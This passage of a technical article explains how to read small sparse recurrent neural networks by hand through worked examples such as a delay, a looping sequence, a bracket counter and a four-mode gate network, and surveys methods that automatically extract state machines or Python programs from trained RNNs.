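Their trained networks came close to these conditions but did not meet them. Some were trained to classify strings as having more opening brackets, more closing brackets or equal numbers of each. Without a bias in the recurrent cell, networks trained on strings of eight brackets averaged 100% accuracy on the training strings, 94.4% on strings of 20 and 85.7% on strings of 50. For networks trained on strings of four, the corresponding averages were 100%, 79.5% and 67.2%. The same group's earlier paper, *Exploring the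 Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022), found that LSTMs did not learn exact counting in normal training either, and that ReLU networks could take downward steps larger or smaller than their upward ones.

Rounding can repair or break a counter. In the example with the missing bias, rounding to two decimals turns 0.5 and −0.498 into 0.5 and −0.5, which removes the drift. But one counter in Primozic's bracket network moves by only 0.04 per bracket, so rounding its steps to the nearest 0.1 would stop it. A slow drift can pass tests that a stopped counter would soon fail.

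Some loops correct small errors. If an Ameo neuron weights its own previous value by 4 and that value has slipped from 1 to 0.9, its total input is 3.6, which is on the flat part of the curve, so it outputs exactly 1 again. *State dependent computation using coupled recurrent networks* (2008) describes the same effect in a different kind of network, where noise did not accumulate over long strings because each step restored the signal. The states to worry about are therefore those that feed back into themselves and hold values between the flat levels.

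A good set of tests needs both long sequences and many short ones, because drift shows up only in long sequences and each sequence tests the initial state only once.

### Making the drawing readable

Since his first experiments with RNNs, Primozic had wanted a visualisation that showed how a network worked, rather than "a random mass of blinking lights". In his bonsai graphs, squares are neurons and circles are states. All the neurons follow the same rule. Each state has at most one incoming edge, from its paired neuron, and passes its value on unchanged.

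A stored value and the neuron that computes its replacement have separate circles, joined by a dashed edge that marks the move to the next time step. If one circle stood for both, the delay graph would seem to send the current input straight to the output.

Signs are hard to follow when Ameo can flip them, so each node and edge takes the colour of the value it is currently passing on. An edge with a weight of −1 that receives −1 gets the colour for +1, which shows the reader what it adds to the next sum. The colours update as the reader steps the graph forward, so there is no need to calculate every state by hand.

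A coloured graph still shows only one moment, so the reader has to remember the earlier ones. For his four-mode network, Primozic added a display like a logic analyser, an instrument that records several signals in a circuit at once. It plots the values of chosen nodes as lines over time, which makes repeating cycles and duplicate signals easy to spot. It can also reveal drift. A change of 0.02 in a counter is nearly invisible as a shade of colour, but the line visibly slopes over a few hundred steps. The reader still has to choose which nodes to plot and which inputs to run, and the plot covers only those inputs.

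Drawing tools now exist for larger sparse models too. In 2026 Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools, launched a visualiser for OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer.

### Whether people understand such drawings

No published study appears to have measured how well people understand sparse recurrent graphs. The closest evidence comes from work on logic circuits, general network diagrams and teaching tools, but none of that work tests the whole task.

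*REVERSIM* (Becker, Wiesen and colleagues, 2023) presents a puzzle game for studying how people reverse-engineer computer chips. Players see a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates and have to set three switches so that every lamp lights up and no danger sign receives current. The team interviewed 14 professionals and tested 170 novices and intermediates online. Professionals said they worked backwards from the outputs, as they do with real circuits, and some wrote their guesses on the diagram. On the harder puzzles, intermediates sometimes did better than novices and sometimes worse, so having some training did not reliably help.

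The game's tutorial highlights wires that carry current, much like Primozic's colours, because this makes mistakes easier to spot. The main puzzles turn the highlighting off to make players reason for themselves. Becker and colleagues left out memory elements to make the game easier for beginners, so the results do not cover the memory that makes a graph recurrent. *I see an IC* (2024) used the same puzzles while tracking participants' eye movements and asking them to describe their thinking, a method that would also suit bonsai graphs.

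The best evidence on diagram size is an experiment by Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*. They asked 22 people with a computer science background to find the shortest path between two nodes in 42 diagrams of 25 to 175 nodes. People failed in more than half of the trials once a diagram had 50 nodes with six edges per node, or more than 100 nodes with two edges per node. Brain activity and other signs of mental effort rose with difficulty and then fell, probably because people had given up.

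The pruned delay graph has six nodes and six edges, far below these limits. Even a bonsai graph with a few dozen nodes should be easy enough to trace. But finding a path requires no arithmetic and no memory of earlier steps, so these numbers are better treated as an upper limit on size, and smaller graphs may still be hard to understand. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of earlier experiments, reports that direct tests of such limits are rare.

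Stepping through an animation may also feel more helpful than it is. Bäuerle, Albus and colleagues (2022), in *exploRNN*, taught 37 students about LSTMs, using either an interactive animated diagram or a text with figures. The abstract says the diagram is particularly helpful for deeper understanding, but the scores do not establish this:

| Average score | Text | Animated diagram |
|---|---|---|
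| Recalling facts | 79.8% | 63.3% |
| Explaining the material | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Applying it to new cases | 58.0% | 68.3% |

Only the difference in recall was statistically significant, and it favoured the text. Students who used the diagram liked it more and found the material easier. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest the diagram may have given them an illusion of knowing, so they stopped studying too soon.

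Their students were learning how LSTMs work in general, not working out what one trained network does. It would be easy to test bonsai graphs directly by giving people a graph with or without colours and traces and asking them to predict its next ten outputs or write the equivalent program.

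## Reading the graph by hand

A pruned graph shows which nodes affect which, but the reader still has to work out what the weights do. For a small graph, the following procedure turns the drawing into a program:

1. List the state nodes and their starting values.
2. Write each neuron as a gate or a sum. Work out its total for every combination of inputs, then find the outputs on the activation curve. If they are all close to 1 or −1, the neuron is a gate. If the totals all fall on one straight stretch of the curve, it is a weighted sum.
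3. Tabulate the transitions. Start from the initial values, apply every possible input, and continue until no new pattern of values appears.
4. Name each pattern after what the inputs leading to it have in common.
5. Write the program and run it alongside the graph.

Primozic mostly published the finished programs for his bonsai networks, but a reader can retrace the steps. One step uses a truth table, and *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* warns that this leaves out a good deal of information about a neuron. The omission matters most when the neuron's output feeds back into the network. If a neuron outputs 0.6 where the table has "true", the network receives 0.6 at the next time step.

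### The two-step delay

Primozic trained this network to output the input from two steps earlier, and −1 for the first two steps. The graph is a chain in which the input feeds one state, that state feeds a second, and the second feeds the output. Ameo inverts the signal a couple of times, but the output has the right sign.

Suppose the two recurrent neurons do the inverting, each with a weight of 1 and no bias, and the output copies the second state. Then the neurons are:

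- new S0 = NOT input
- new S1 = NOT old S0
- output = old S1

The starting values follow from the task. The first output has to be false, so S1 starts false. The second output is NOT the starting value of S0, and it also has to be false, so S0 starts true. On the input true, false, false, true, the network does this:

| Step | Input | S0 before | S1 before | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | false |
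| 2 | false | false | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | true | true | false | false |

S1 holds the bit from two steps ago, but S0 holds the opposite of the last bit. Someone who labelled S0 "last bit" would predict its value wrong every time, even though the network's output is right.

The reader can remove such inversions without changing what the network does. Ameo's curve has the property that A(−x) = −A(x), so reversing the sign of every weight into a neuron, along with its bias, reverses its output. To make S0 hold the last bit itself, reverse the signs of everything going into its neuron, its starting value, and every weight leaving S0. (A connection from S0 to itself changes sign twice and stays as it was.) With S0 the right way round, the program is

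```
last, before_last = False, False
for bit in bits:
    output = before_last
    last, before_last = bit, last
```

The task needs two bits of memory. The graph has two states, and all four patterns of those states occur, so this network stores nothing unnecessary.

### A loop with a trap

The next network has no input. It has to output −1, −1, 1 over and over. Primozic expected a ring of three states that passed the values −1, −1 and 1 around, but training found a solution with only two:

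```
S0, S1 = True, False
while True:
    S0, S1, out = S0 == S1, not S0, S1
```

The last line updates everything at once from the old values. One neuron computes XNOR, which is true when its two inputs are equal, and another computes NOT. The full transition table has four rows:

| S0, S1 | Output | Next S0, S1 | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, false | −1 | false, false | first −1 |
| false, false | −1 | true, true | second −1 |
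| true, true | 1 | true, false | the 1 |
| false, true | 1 | false, true | unused |

The first three rows make up the loop. S1 alone gives the output, and S0 is there to tell the two −1 steps apart.

The fourth row maps the state (false, true) to itself, because the XNOR gives false and the NOT gives true. Once in this state, the network stays there and outputs 1 forever. The network never reaches this state from its normal starting values, so ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. Nothing in training discouraged it, because the loss depends only on states that the network visits. Any other next state for that row would have put the network back in the loop after one step.

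The trap matters to anyone who changes states by hand to see what they do. Of the six ways to flip one state value during the loop, two lead to the trap and four leave the loop running but out of step. An experimenter who saw only a stuck output might conclude that the flipped state was essential to the loop, when the cause is a row of the table that the network doesn't normally use. The ring Primozic expected would have been worse. Three binary states have eight patterns, of which the correct loop uses three, and a ring that only copies values would never recover from any of the other five.

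A spare pattern can also be harmless. Primozic took another task from Mordvintsev's post, in which each 1 in the input makes the output stay at 1 for the next two steps as well. The network again has two states:

```
S0, S1 = True, False
for bit in bits:
    out = (not S0) or S1 or bit
    S0, S1 = not bit, not (S0 or bit)
```

A single neuron can compute the output from S0, S1 and the input, using weights of −1, 1 and 1 respectively and a bias of 4. When the output should be false, the total is 1 and Ameo gives −1. Otherwise, the total is at least 3 and Ameo gives 1.

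The program looks odd until the reader tabulates it. Only three patterns occur:

| S0, S1 | What has happened | Output | Next if input is 1 | Next if input is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, false | no 1 in the last two steps | the input | false, false | true, false |
| false, false | the last input was 1 | 1 | false, false | true, true |
| true, true | the last 1 was two steps ago | 1 | false, false | true, false |

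The task needs exactly these three states, because the output must stay at 1 for two more steps, one more, or none. The unused pattern (false, true) behaves the same as (false, false), so the network recovers from it.

The table also shows that, in this network, a 1 that arrives while the output is already held starts the two steps again, which the task description doesn't specify. An input of 1 always leads to (false, false), so the output is true whenever any of the last three inputs was 1.

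### The bracket counter

In the bracket task, the input is −1 for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one. The output should be 1 when every bracket so far has been closed, and −1 otherwise. A finite-state machine for this task needs one state for each nesting depth, including zero, so capping the depth at eight gives nine states.

Primozic's network has only two states because one of them is a counter that can take many values. The counter falls by 0.04 for each opening bracket and rises by 0.04 for each closing one. To get this, he had to set Ameo fully to its piecewise linear version. The counter stays on the middle segment, where A(x) = −x, so its neuron acts as a sum rather than a gate. The output switches from −1 to 1 once the counter reaches a threshold.

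The straight segment is probably important. Squashing functions such as tanh curve everywhere, so the same input moves the state by different amounts at different depths. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) tested plain RNNs and LSTMs on this kind of task. On brackets longer and deeper than those in training, the best plain RNN got only 24.4% of sequences right, while LSTMs were perfect in nine out of ten trials.

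The other state is an oscillator that switches between slightly positive and slightly negative at every step, whatever the input. Primozic was not entirely sure why the network needed it.

One possible explanation is that it makes the threshold easier to hit. Every bracket changes the depth by exactly one, so the depth is even after an even number of brackets and odd after an odd number. An oscillator that keeps time therefore also tracks whether the depth is odd or even. Suppose the counter starts at 0 and the oscillator adds 0.02 on even steps and subtracts 0.02 on odd ones:

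| Depth | Counter | Oscillator | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| 2 | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −0.12 | −0.02 | −0.14 |

With the counter alone, only 0.04 separates "balanced" from the nearest unbalanced depth. Adding the oscillator doubles the gap to 0.08. A single Ameo neuron needs a weight of 50 to turn a gap of 0.04 into a full swing from −1 to 1, but only 25 for a gap of 0.08.

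This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test. With these numbers, starting the oscillator in the opposite phase would give depths 0 and 1 the same sum, −0.02, so the network should then confuse them. If it didn't, the oscillator would have to be doing something else.

Nothing in the graph limits the network to the trained depth of eight. The middle segment runs from −1 to 1, and each step is 0.04. If the counter starts at 0, it can go down 25 steps before it leaves the segment, so the network might handle brackets nested 25 deep.

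After that, further opening brackets would make the counter alternate between −0.96 and −1, because the curve turns back at −1. After 30 opening brackets it would be at −0.96, and 24 closing brackets would bring it back to 0. The network would then classify the string as balanced even though six brackets were still open. The designer of a nine-state machine has to decide what happens at a ninth open bracket, because the machine has no row for it.

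Long strings are a separate problem from deep ones. The counter in Primozic's program meets the two conditions that El-Naggar and colleagues proved for exact counting, since its steps are equal and opposite and it keeps its old value in full. The trained weights probably meet them only approximately. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, the same group trained networks with a single hidden unit on up to 50 brackets and tested them on strings of 1,000. Almost all of them failed on every string:

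| Type of network | Accuracy on 52 to 100 brackets | Average position of first mistake in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 917 |
| ReLU | 74.2% | 872 |
| GRU | 92.5% | 473 |

The LSTMs had perfect accuracy on strings twice as long as the training strings, but this did not mean that they counted exactly, because they got all of the longest strings wrong. Only one network, a ReLU network, got any of the longest strings right, and its accuracy on them was 4%.

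The team also diagnosed faulty counters by feeding the networks 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones and recording where the first mistake came. Most LSTMs failed shortly before the end, because their closing steps were slightly too big and the count reached zero early. Most ReLU networks failed at the last bracket, because their closing steps were too small and some of the count was left over. GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began, because the size of their steps depended on the depth. A reader could use the same test to see which way Primozic's counter errs.

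### When the expected counter is missing

Knowing the task can lead a reader to the wrong explanation. In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained 20 networks, each with two hidden units, on strings of up to 11 a's followed by the same number of b's. The best network handled strings with up to 18 a's. Wiles and Elman expected the value of one or both hidden units to rise or fall steadily with each a, but when they plotted the values, both units oscillated.

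Wiles and Elman looked at what each unit did while the input stayed the same. During the a's, one unit jumps back and forth across a resting value, and each jump is smaller than the last. The first b turns that unit off and the other one on. The second unit also jumps back and forth, but its jumps grow until one crosses a threshold and the network predicts the end of the string. They compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

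Suppose each a multiplies the distance from the resting value by −0.7, where the minus sign means the value switches sides. After n a's, the distance has shrunk by a factor of 0.7ⁿ. If each b multiplies the distance by 1/(−0.7), or about −1.43, exactly n b's undo the shrinking. The two rates should therefore be reciprocals.

*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995) measured these rates in four networks trained on the same task. One of them was the network Wiles had found:

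| Behaviour | Rate per a | Rate per b | Ideal rate per b | Longest n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating (Wiles) | −0.637 | −1.536 | −1.570 | 25 |
| Oscillating | −0.710 | −1.455 | −1.409 | 16 |
| Steady | 0.408 | 0.832 | 2.450 | 8 |
| Steady | 0.242 | 1.290 | 4.136 | 7 |

The steady networks look much more like counters than the oscillating networks, but they don't count nearly as far. In one steady network, one unit falls with each a and the other with each b, so a reader could easily label them "number of a's" and "number of b's". However, the steady networks' rates are far from reciprocal, and these networks could not handle all the training strings. The oscillating networks count much further even though they look nothing like counters. This is a sample of only four networks, but it shows that a reader should measure the step sizes before trusting a familiar label.

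Longer training did not help Wiles and Elman's 20 networks. After 2 million inputs, four worked up to n = 12 and one up to n = 18. After 3 million, none worked beyond n = 11. Primozic's advice to keep training long after the outputs are right may not apply to networks whose memory depends on finely balanced values.

Such values are also hard to round. At a rate of −0.71 per a, the distance after 16 a's is about 0.4% of its starting value, so rounding the state to two decimals would erase the count. Rodriguez and Wiles likewise note that precision matters in these networks. They also found that the shrinking and growing happened along directions that mixed the hidden units, so neither unit holds the count by itself, and a reader who labels one node at a time would miss it.

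*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* cites evidence that, across many tasks, plain RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs end up with the same arrangement of resting values. But the arrangement alone does not determine how far a network can count. In three of the four networks in the table, the a's pull the state towards one point and the b's push it away from another. Of these, the networks that count well are the ones whose rates of pull and push match closely.

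### The four-mode network

The hardest network Primozic tried to read was the one for the four-mode task. In this task, the network applies a logic gate to two operands, and an input called change_mode switches it to the next gate (XOR, AND, NOR, NAND, then XOR again). The network's graph had two visibly separate parts, a group of states with complicated connections among themselves and a dense group of neurons connected to the operands and the output.

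**The part he could read.** The change_mode input feeds the group of states, which suggested that this group kept track of the mode. Primozic plotted the states over time and found two useful signals. One moves through low, zero, high and zero, and the other stays high for two mode changes and then low for two. Both move only when change_mode is true. Together they give four combinations:

| Step in the cycle | First signal | Second signal | Combination | 2 × first + second |
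|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | high | LH | −1 |
| 2 | zero | high | ZH | 1 |
| 3 | high | low | HL | 1 |
| 4 | zero | low | ZL | −1 |

The first signal alone cannot represent the mode because it is zero in two of the four modes. The second signal distinguishes those two. If it switched at every mode change instead of every other one, it would have the same value in both, and the network could not distinguish two gates.

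The last column treats low, zero and high as −1, 0 and 1 and gives a new signal with only two values, so a reader can replace the three-level signal with a bit. The mode is then a two-bit code, the shortest possible for four modes, and exactly one bit changes at each step. The starting values show which combination stands for XOR, and the other three follow in order.

A state that has to stay at zero while change_mode is false may drift, because an Ameo neuron's curve slopes at 0. The neuron can restore values near 1 or −1 because the curve is flat at its ends. Long runs without a mode change, starting from ZH or ZL, would show whether the state drifts.

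He could not read the other part, which includes the two six-input neurons. It combines the mode with the operands through chains of complicated logic functions to produce the output.

It is easy to say what this part has to compute. All four gates treat the two operands alike, so only the number of true operands matters:

| Mode | None true | One true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | false | true | false |
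| AND | false | false | true |
| NOR | true | false | false |
| NAND | true | true | false |

A person could build most of this from one Ameo neuron. With a weight of 0.6 on each operand, the neuron's outputs have the right signs for XOR when the bias is −1, for AND when it is −2.6, for NOR when it is 0.4, and for NAND when it is −0.4. The rest of the circuit would only have to supply the right bias for each mode. The trained network's solution is more complicated, and the table does not explain how the neurons produce it.

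### Why reading gets harder

The networks differ most obviously in the number of inputs per neuron. The delay needs truth tables with two rows, the three-step loop needs four, and the neuron that holds its output at 1 needs eight. A neuron with six binary inputs needs 64, or 96 if one of those inputs has three levels. A computer can fill in such a table instantly, but the result is hard to interpret because most functions of six inputs have no familiar name. In a chain of such neurons, the reader cannot replace one with a word like XNOR before moving on to the next.

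Some of those inputs were redundant. In the four-mode network, for example, two of the states that carry the low-zero-high-zero signal are inverted copies of each other. If a neuron receives both, with weights of 1.5 on the first and −0.5 on its inverse, the reader can replace them with a single edge of weight 2 from the first. Each such merger of two-level signals halves the truth table, so two mergers would cut 64 rows to 16. Primozic noticed that some inputs could be combined but did not report combining them, so part of what he left unread may be simpler than it looks.

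States that look like copies are not always redundant. *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs* describes how to build a plain RNN that remembers nested brackets of several types up to a fixed depth. The network has two sets of states, each able to hold the whole list of open brackets. When it reads an opening bracket, it writes the updated list to one set and clears the other. When it reads a closing bracket, it does the reverse. The two sets have similar wiring, but deleting either one would break the network. Plotting the values over time would show that the sets are not copies, because copies change together and only one of these sets holds the list at a time.

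The same design shows how much shorter a good description can be. With two types of bracket and a depth of eight, a finite-state machine needs 511 states, one for each possible list of open brackets. The RNN needs 32 hidden units, which a reader can describe together as two versions of a set of eight slots, each with room for one bracket. However, this network was built by hand, and the paper does not show that training finds it.

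Analogue states are easier to read in plots than in tables. Primozic found the waves in his binary adder, with periods such as 4, 8 and 32, by plotting the first-layer neurons' outputs against the sum of the two numbers. The bracket counter is simpler because its value changes by a fixed amount, so one line of code describes it. That code is accurate only while the counter stays on the straight segment, so a reader has to include that range in the explanation.

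Separate modules helped most in the four-mode network. The mode depends only on past values of change_mode, so Primozic could work out that part of the graph while ignoring the rest. A reader can then replace the states that track the mode with a four-step counter and study the output neurons one mode at a time, with the mode signals held constant. Within one mode, a neuron whose inputs are four mode signals and two operands has only four rows left in its truth table.

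Primozic also knew the target program in advance, so he was looking for a four-step counter. Someone with only the weights would have to discover that there were four modes. Wiles and Elman's case shows that even a reader who knows the task can look for the wrong mechanism.

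## Extracting a state machine or a program automatically

The slow parts of reading a graph by hand are tabulating the states and working out what each one stands for. Researchers have been trying to automate both since the early 1990s. Some methods return a finite-state machine and others return a program. Most also work on dense networks.

### A grid over the state space

The states of a well-trained network tend to form clusters. If each cluster stands for one state of a machine, the clusters and the moves between them describe the whole machine. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, find them as follows, for networks that accept or reject strings and whose N state values all lie between 0 and 1:

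1. Cut the range of each state value into q equal intervals, which divides the state space into qᴺ boxes.
2. Start from the network's initial state. Its box is the machine's first state.
3. Feed in each possible symbol and see which box the network lands in. A new box becomes a new machine state, represented by the exact values that first reached it. For an old box, just record the transition.
4. Repeat from every new box until no more appear.
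5. Mark a machine state as accepting if the output neuron is above 0.5 there, then merge machine states that behave identically.

The search only visits boxes that the network reaches, usually a small fraction of the total.

Suppose a network has one state value h, which starts at 0, and each new bit x changes it to (h + x)/2. The network outputs 1 if h is at least 0.5. With q = 2, the search finds two boxes, one for each value of the last bit. With q = 4 it finds four, one for each combination of the last two bits, and with q = 8 it finds eight. The output depends only on the last bit, so step 5 reduces each of these machines to the same two-state machine.

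But if the output threshold is 0.3, the machine's output can depend on the grid. The string 1, 1, 0 takes h through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375, so the network outputs 1. The machines from q = 2 and q = 4 both output 0, because the first state to reach the box where the string ends was below 0.3. The machine from q = 8 correctly outputs 1. Omlin and Giles look for the smallest q whose machine fits the training strings. This works only if those strings include the cases where the machines differ.

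The extracted machine can also be more reliable than the network. Omlin and Giles trained networks with eight state neurons on 1,000 strings. The networks misclassified 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols but 4.6% of 100-symbol strings, because their internal states became less stable as the strings got longer. A transition table cannot drift in this way, which helps someone who wants the intended rule but hides the network's mistakes from someone who wants to know what the network does.

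### Kolen's objection

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* argues that the extracted machine may be a product of the grid. States that are close together can still lead to different outputs later, which makes them different states by the test used earlier for a task's minimum memory. Kolen ran a network with three state values from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The outputs agreed at first, but at the seventh step some of the points crossed the boundary between the two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole region the network moves in. States that share a box in such a network will eventually separate, however small the boxes are.

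Kolen's other example is a white dot on a spinning wheel. An observer writes "l" or "r" at regular intervals, depending on which side the dot is on. If a turn takes nine intervals, the record has runs of four and five letters. Wheels of different speeds can produce runs of any length, but neighbouring runs differ in length by at most one. No finite-state machine can check this rule, because it would have to count without limit. Dividing the circle into three zones makes the same wheels appear more complex, because even a machine with a stack cannot check the resulting rule.

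The wheel example is less damaging than it looks, because a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of run pair. Pooling all the wheels creates the need for unlimited counting. The diverging network is a more serious problem.

One reply comes from *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* (Casey, 1996), which showed that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the smallest machine for that computation. In that case the right division of the state space exists, and the observer only has to find it. Casey also argued that finite-state computation is the only kind of algorithmic computation that networks with noisy states can perform. The original proof of this was technically incorrect, and Casey later published *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize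 Only Regular Languages*.

Without noise, RNNs can learn languages that no finite-state machine can process, as Wiles, Blair and Bodén point out in *Representation Beyond Finite States*. One example is the language of aⁿbⁿ strings that Wiles and Elman used. A finite machine extracted from such a network can be correct only for strings up to some length.

Another approach is to make the network discrete from the start. Das and Mozer built clustering into training, treating each state as a noisy copy of one of a few discrete states and estimating the original. Kolen accepted that the objection hardly matters to an engineer who extracts a machine and then discards the network.

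Hidden states can also be grouped by behaviour instead of distance. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* (Jacobsson, Frank and Federici) extracts machines this way without using the network's wiring or weights. *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahed and Omlin, 2004) ignores the hidden states and infers the machine from the network's inputs and outputs.

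### Queries and counterexamples

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use both the network's behaviour and its hidden states. Their method relies on L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns a machine from the answers to two kinds of question: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is wrong, the answer must include a counterexample, a string that the machine misclassifies.

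Take the language of all strings without three 0s in a row. L\* first asks about the empty string, 0 and 1. All three belong, so it proposes a one-state machine that accepts everything. The counterexample is 000. A simple version of L\* then tests what happens when each string continues with the endings of that counterexample:

| String so far | Then nothing | Then 0 | Then 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
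| (empty) | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

Strings with the same row count as the same state, which gives a correct machine with four states. A 1 in any of the first three states leads back to the top row's state, and a string that contains 000 is rejected no matter what follows.

To find out whether a string belongs, Weiss and colleagues simply run the network on it. Checking a whole machine is harder because there are infinitely many strings. They compare the L\* machine with a second one, which they extract much as Omlin and Giles did, except that the state space starts as a single region. They explore the two machines side by side and look for conflicts:

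- If the network and the L\* machine classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample, and L\* revises its machine.
- If two strings reach the same region but different L\* states, some ending must make the L\* machine classify them differently. Weiss and colleagues add that ending to both strings and run them through the network. Either the network disagrees with the L\* machine, which gives a counterexample, or it also treats the two strings differently. In that case the region is too coarse, and they split it.

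This largely resolves the worry about the observer's grid, because every split follows from particular strings that the network treats differently. The first split is cruder and can create up to about a thousand regions at once, to keep the search from settling too soon on a machine that is too small. A chaotic network could still force endless splits.

The method was fast on networks that had learned simple rules, recovering the correct machine in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on 54 randomly generated machines and recovered exactly the same language in 36 cases. They tried a fixed grid with q = 2 on some of these networks, which gave 2⁵⁰ boxes for even the smallest. After 1,000 seconds, the grid method had not produced a complete machine, and its partial machines often had more than 60,000 states.

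The method also exposed networks that had learned the wrong rule. One network, trained on a bracket-matching task, classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to L\*'s machine, until the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Another network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet it accepted "25.net". The method found this error within seconds but could not extract a machine that matched the whole network. When time ran out, L\*'s machine had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

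Even when the two machines agree, they may both differ from the network. In one run, the method stopped at a two-state machine that matched the network poorly.

Even a correct state machine may not explain much. It gives the transitions between unnamed states without connecting them to the network's weights, and when the task involves a long delay, it is far bigger than a program for the same task. Turning the machine into a program requires breaking its states down into variables.

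### MIPS and the smallest network

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a method designed to train an RNN on a task and turn the result into Python without human help. In the RNN, one small ReLU network computes the new state from the old state and the input, and another computes the output from the new state. The last layer of each network is linear, so the state can hold any number.

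MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. A network's size is set by the number of values in its state and the width and depth of each of its two small networks. These five numbers give about 75 million combinations, which MIPS ranks by simplicity, with shallow networks first, then small states, then narrow layers. At each size, it trains five networks from different random starts. If none of them gets a whole batch of 65,536 test sequences right, MIPS skips ahead in the ranking. Once a size works, it searches back for a smaller one. All five attempts can fail at a size that is large enough, so the result is not necessarily the smallest possible network.

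A single state value was enough for 16 of the 62 tasks, and the hardest needed 81. According to the network sizes in the journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), running parity took one state value and two ReLU neurons to update it. The ReLU formula for XOR given earlier also uses two neurons.

### Undoing arbitrary mixtures

A small network can still be unreadable. Suppose a network has to output the previous input. A clear solution keeps the latest input in a and the one before it in b:

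new a = x, new b = a, output = new b

But the network could just as well store p = a + b and q = a − b:

new p = x + (p + q)/2, new q = x − (p + q)/2, output = (new p − new q)/2

Both versions give the same outputs. The clear version has three edges, while the mixed one has eight, and neither p nor q has a simple meaning.

In general, if the update is linear, h can be replaced by Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, as long as the weights change to match:

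| Weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Old state to new state | W | AWA⁻¹ |
| Input to state | V | AV |
| Bias of the state | b | Ab |
| State to output | U | UA⁻¹ |

The same trick works on MIPS networks with a nonlinear update, because the layers that write and read the state are linear. Training starts from random weights, so it usually ends at a random mixture. (The bonsai cell has much less of this freedom because it applies Ameo to each state value separately.) A sparsity penalty favours the clear version during training. MIPS mostly looks for it afterwards, with five "normalisers" that it always applies in the same order:

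1. **Whitening** rescales the state so that its values vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated. This makes the next step numerically stable.
2. **Jordan normal form** tries to choose A so that no state value affects any other. Some networks don't allow this. In a delay, for instance, values have to pass along a chain, and the Jordan form keeps the chain as a row of 1s just above the diagonal of W.
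3. **Toeplitz** uses the choices of A that leave W unchanged to simplify V, so that each input enters a chain at as few places as possible.
4. **De-bias** finds constants in the state that the next step ignores and moves them to the output.
5. **Quantisation** rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

The Jordan form is very sensitive to small errors. If the second of two state values feeds the first with weight 1 and nothing flows back, the Jordan form shows a chain. If training leaves a return weight of 0.01, the exact Jordan form instead shows two separate values, one multiplied by 0.1 at each step and the other by −0.1. MIPS therefore uses a very generous tolerance, ignoring deviations of up to 0.7.

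Michaud and colleagues show the effect on a network that adds up the last five inputs. Without the normalisers, MIPS produced a program equivalent to this one:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 198, -11, -3, 483, 0
for x in numbers:
    a, b, c, d, e = (
        -b + c + 190,
        b - c - d - e + x + 480,
        b - e + 8,
        -b + e - x + 472,
        a + b - e - 187,
    )
    output = -d + 483
```

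With them, it produced this:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 0, 0, 0, 0, 0
for x in numbers:
    a, b, c, d, e = x, a, b, c, d
    output = a + b + c + d + e
```

The first program is correct too. If the input is a single 1 followed by zeros, its variables go through these values:

| Step | Input | a | b | c | d | e | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 198 | −11 | −3 | 483 | 0 | |
| 1 | 1 | 198 | −10 | −3 | 482 | 0 | 1 |
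| 2 | 0 | 197 | −9 | −2 | 482 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 197 | −10 | −2 | 482 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 198 | −10 | −2 | 482 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 198 | −10 | −2 | 482 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 198 | −11 | −3 | 483 | 0 | 0 |

The 1 counts for exactly five steps, and then every variable returns to its starting value. The program only adds and subtracts, so the effects of several inputs add up. This one test therefore shows that the program works for any sequence, though few readers would guess that from the code.

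### From clusters to code

MIPS next runs the network on its training data, records the states, and looks for either of two patterns.

**Bits.** If the states form 2ᵇ tight clusters, MIPS treats each cluster as a pattern of b bits. It tries every way of assigning patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. This quickly becomes impractical as b grows, since two bits allow 24 assignments, three allow 40,320, and four allow about 21 trillion.

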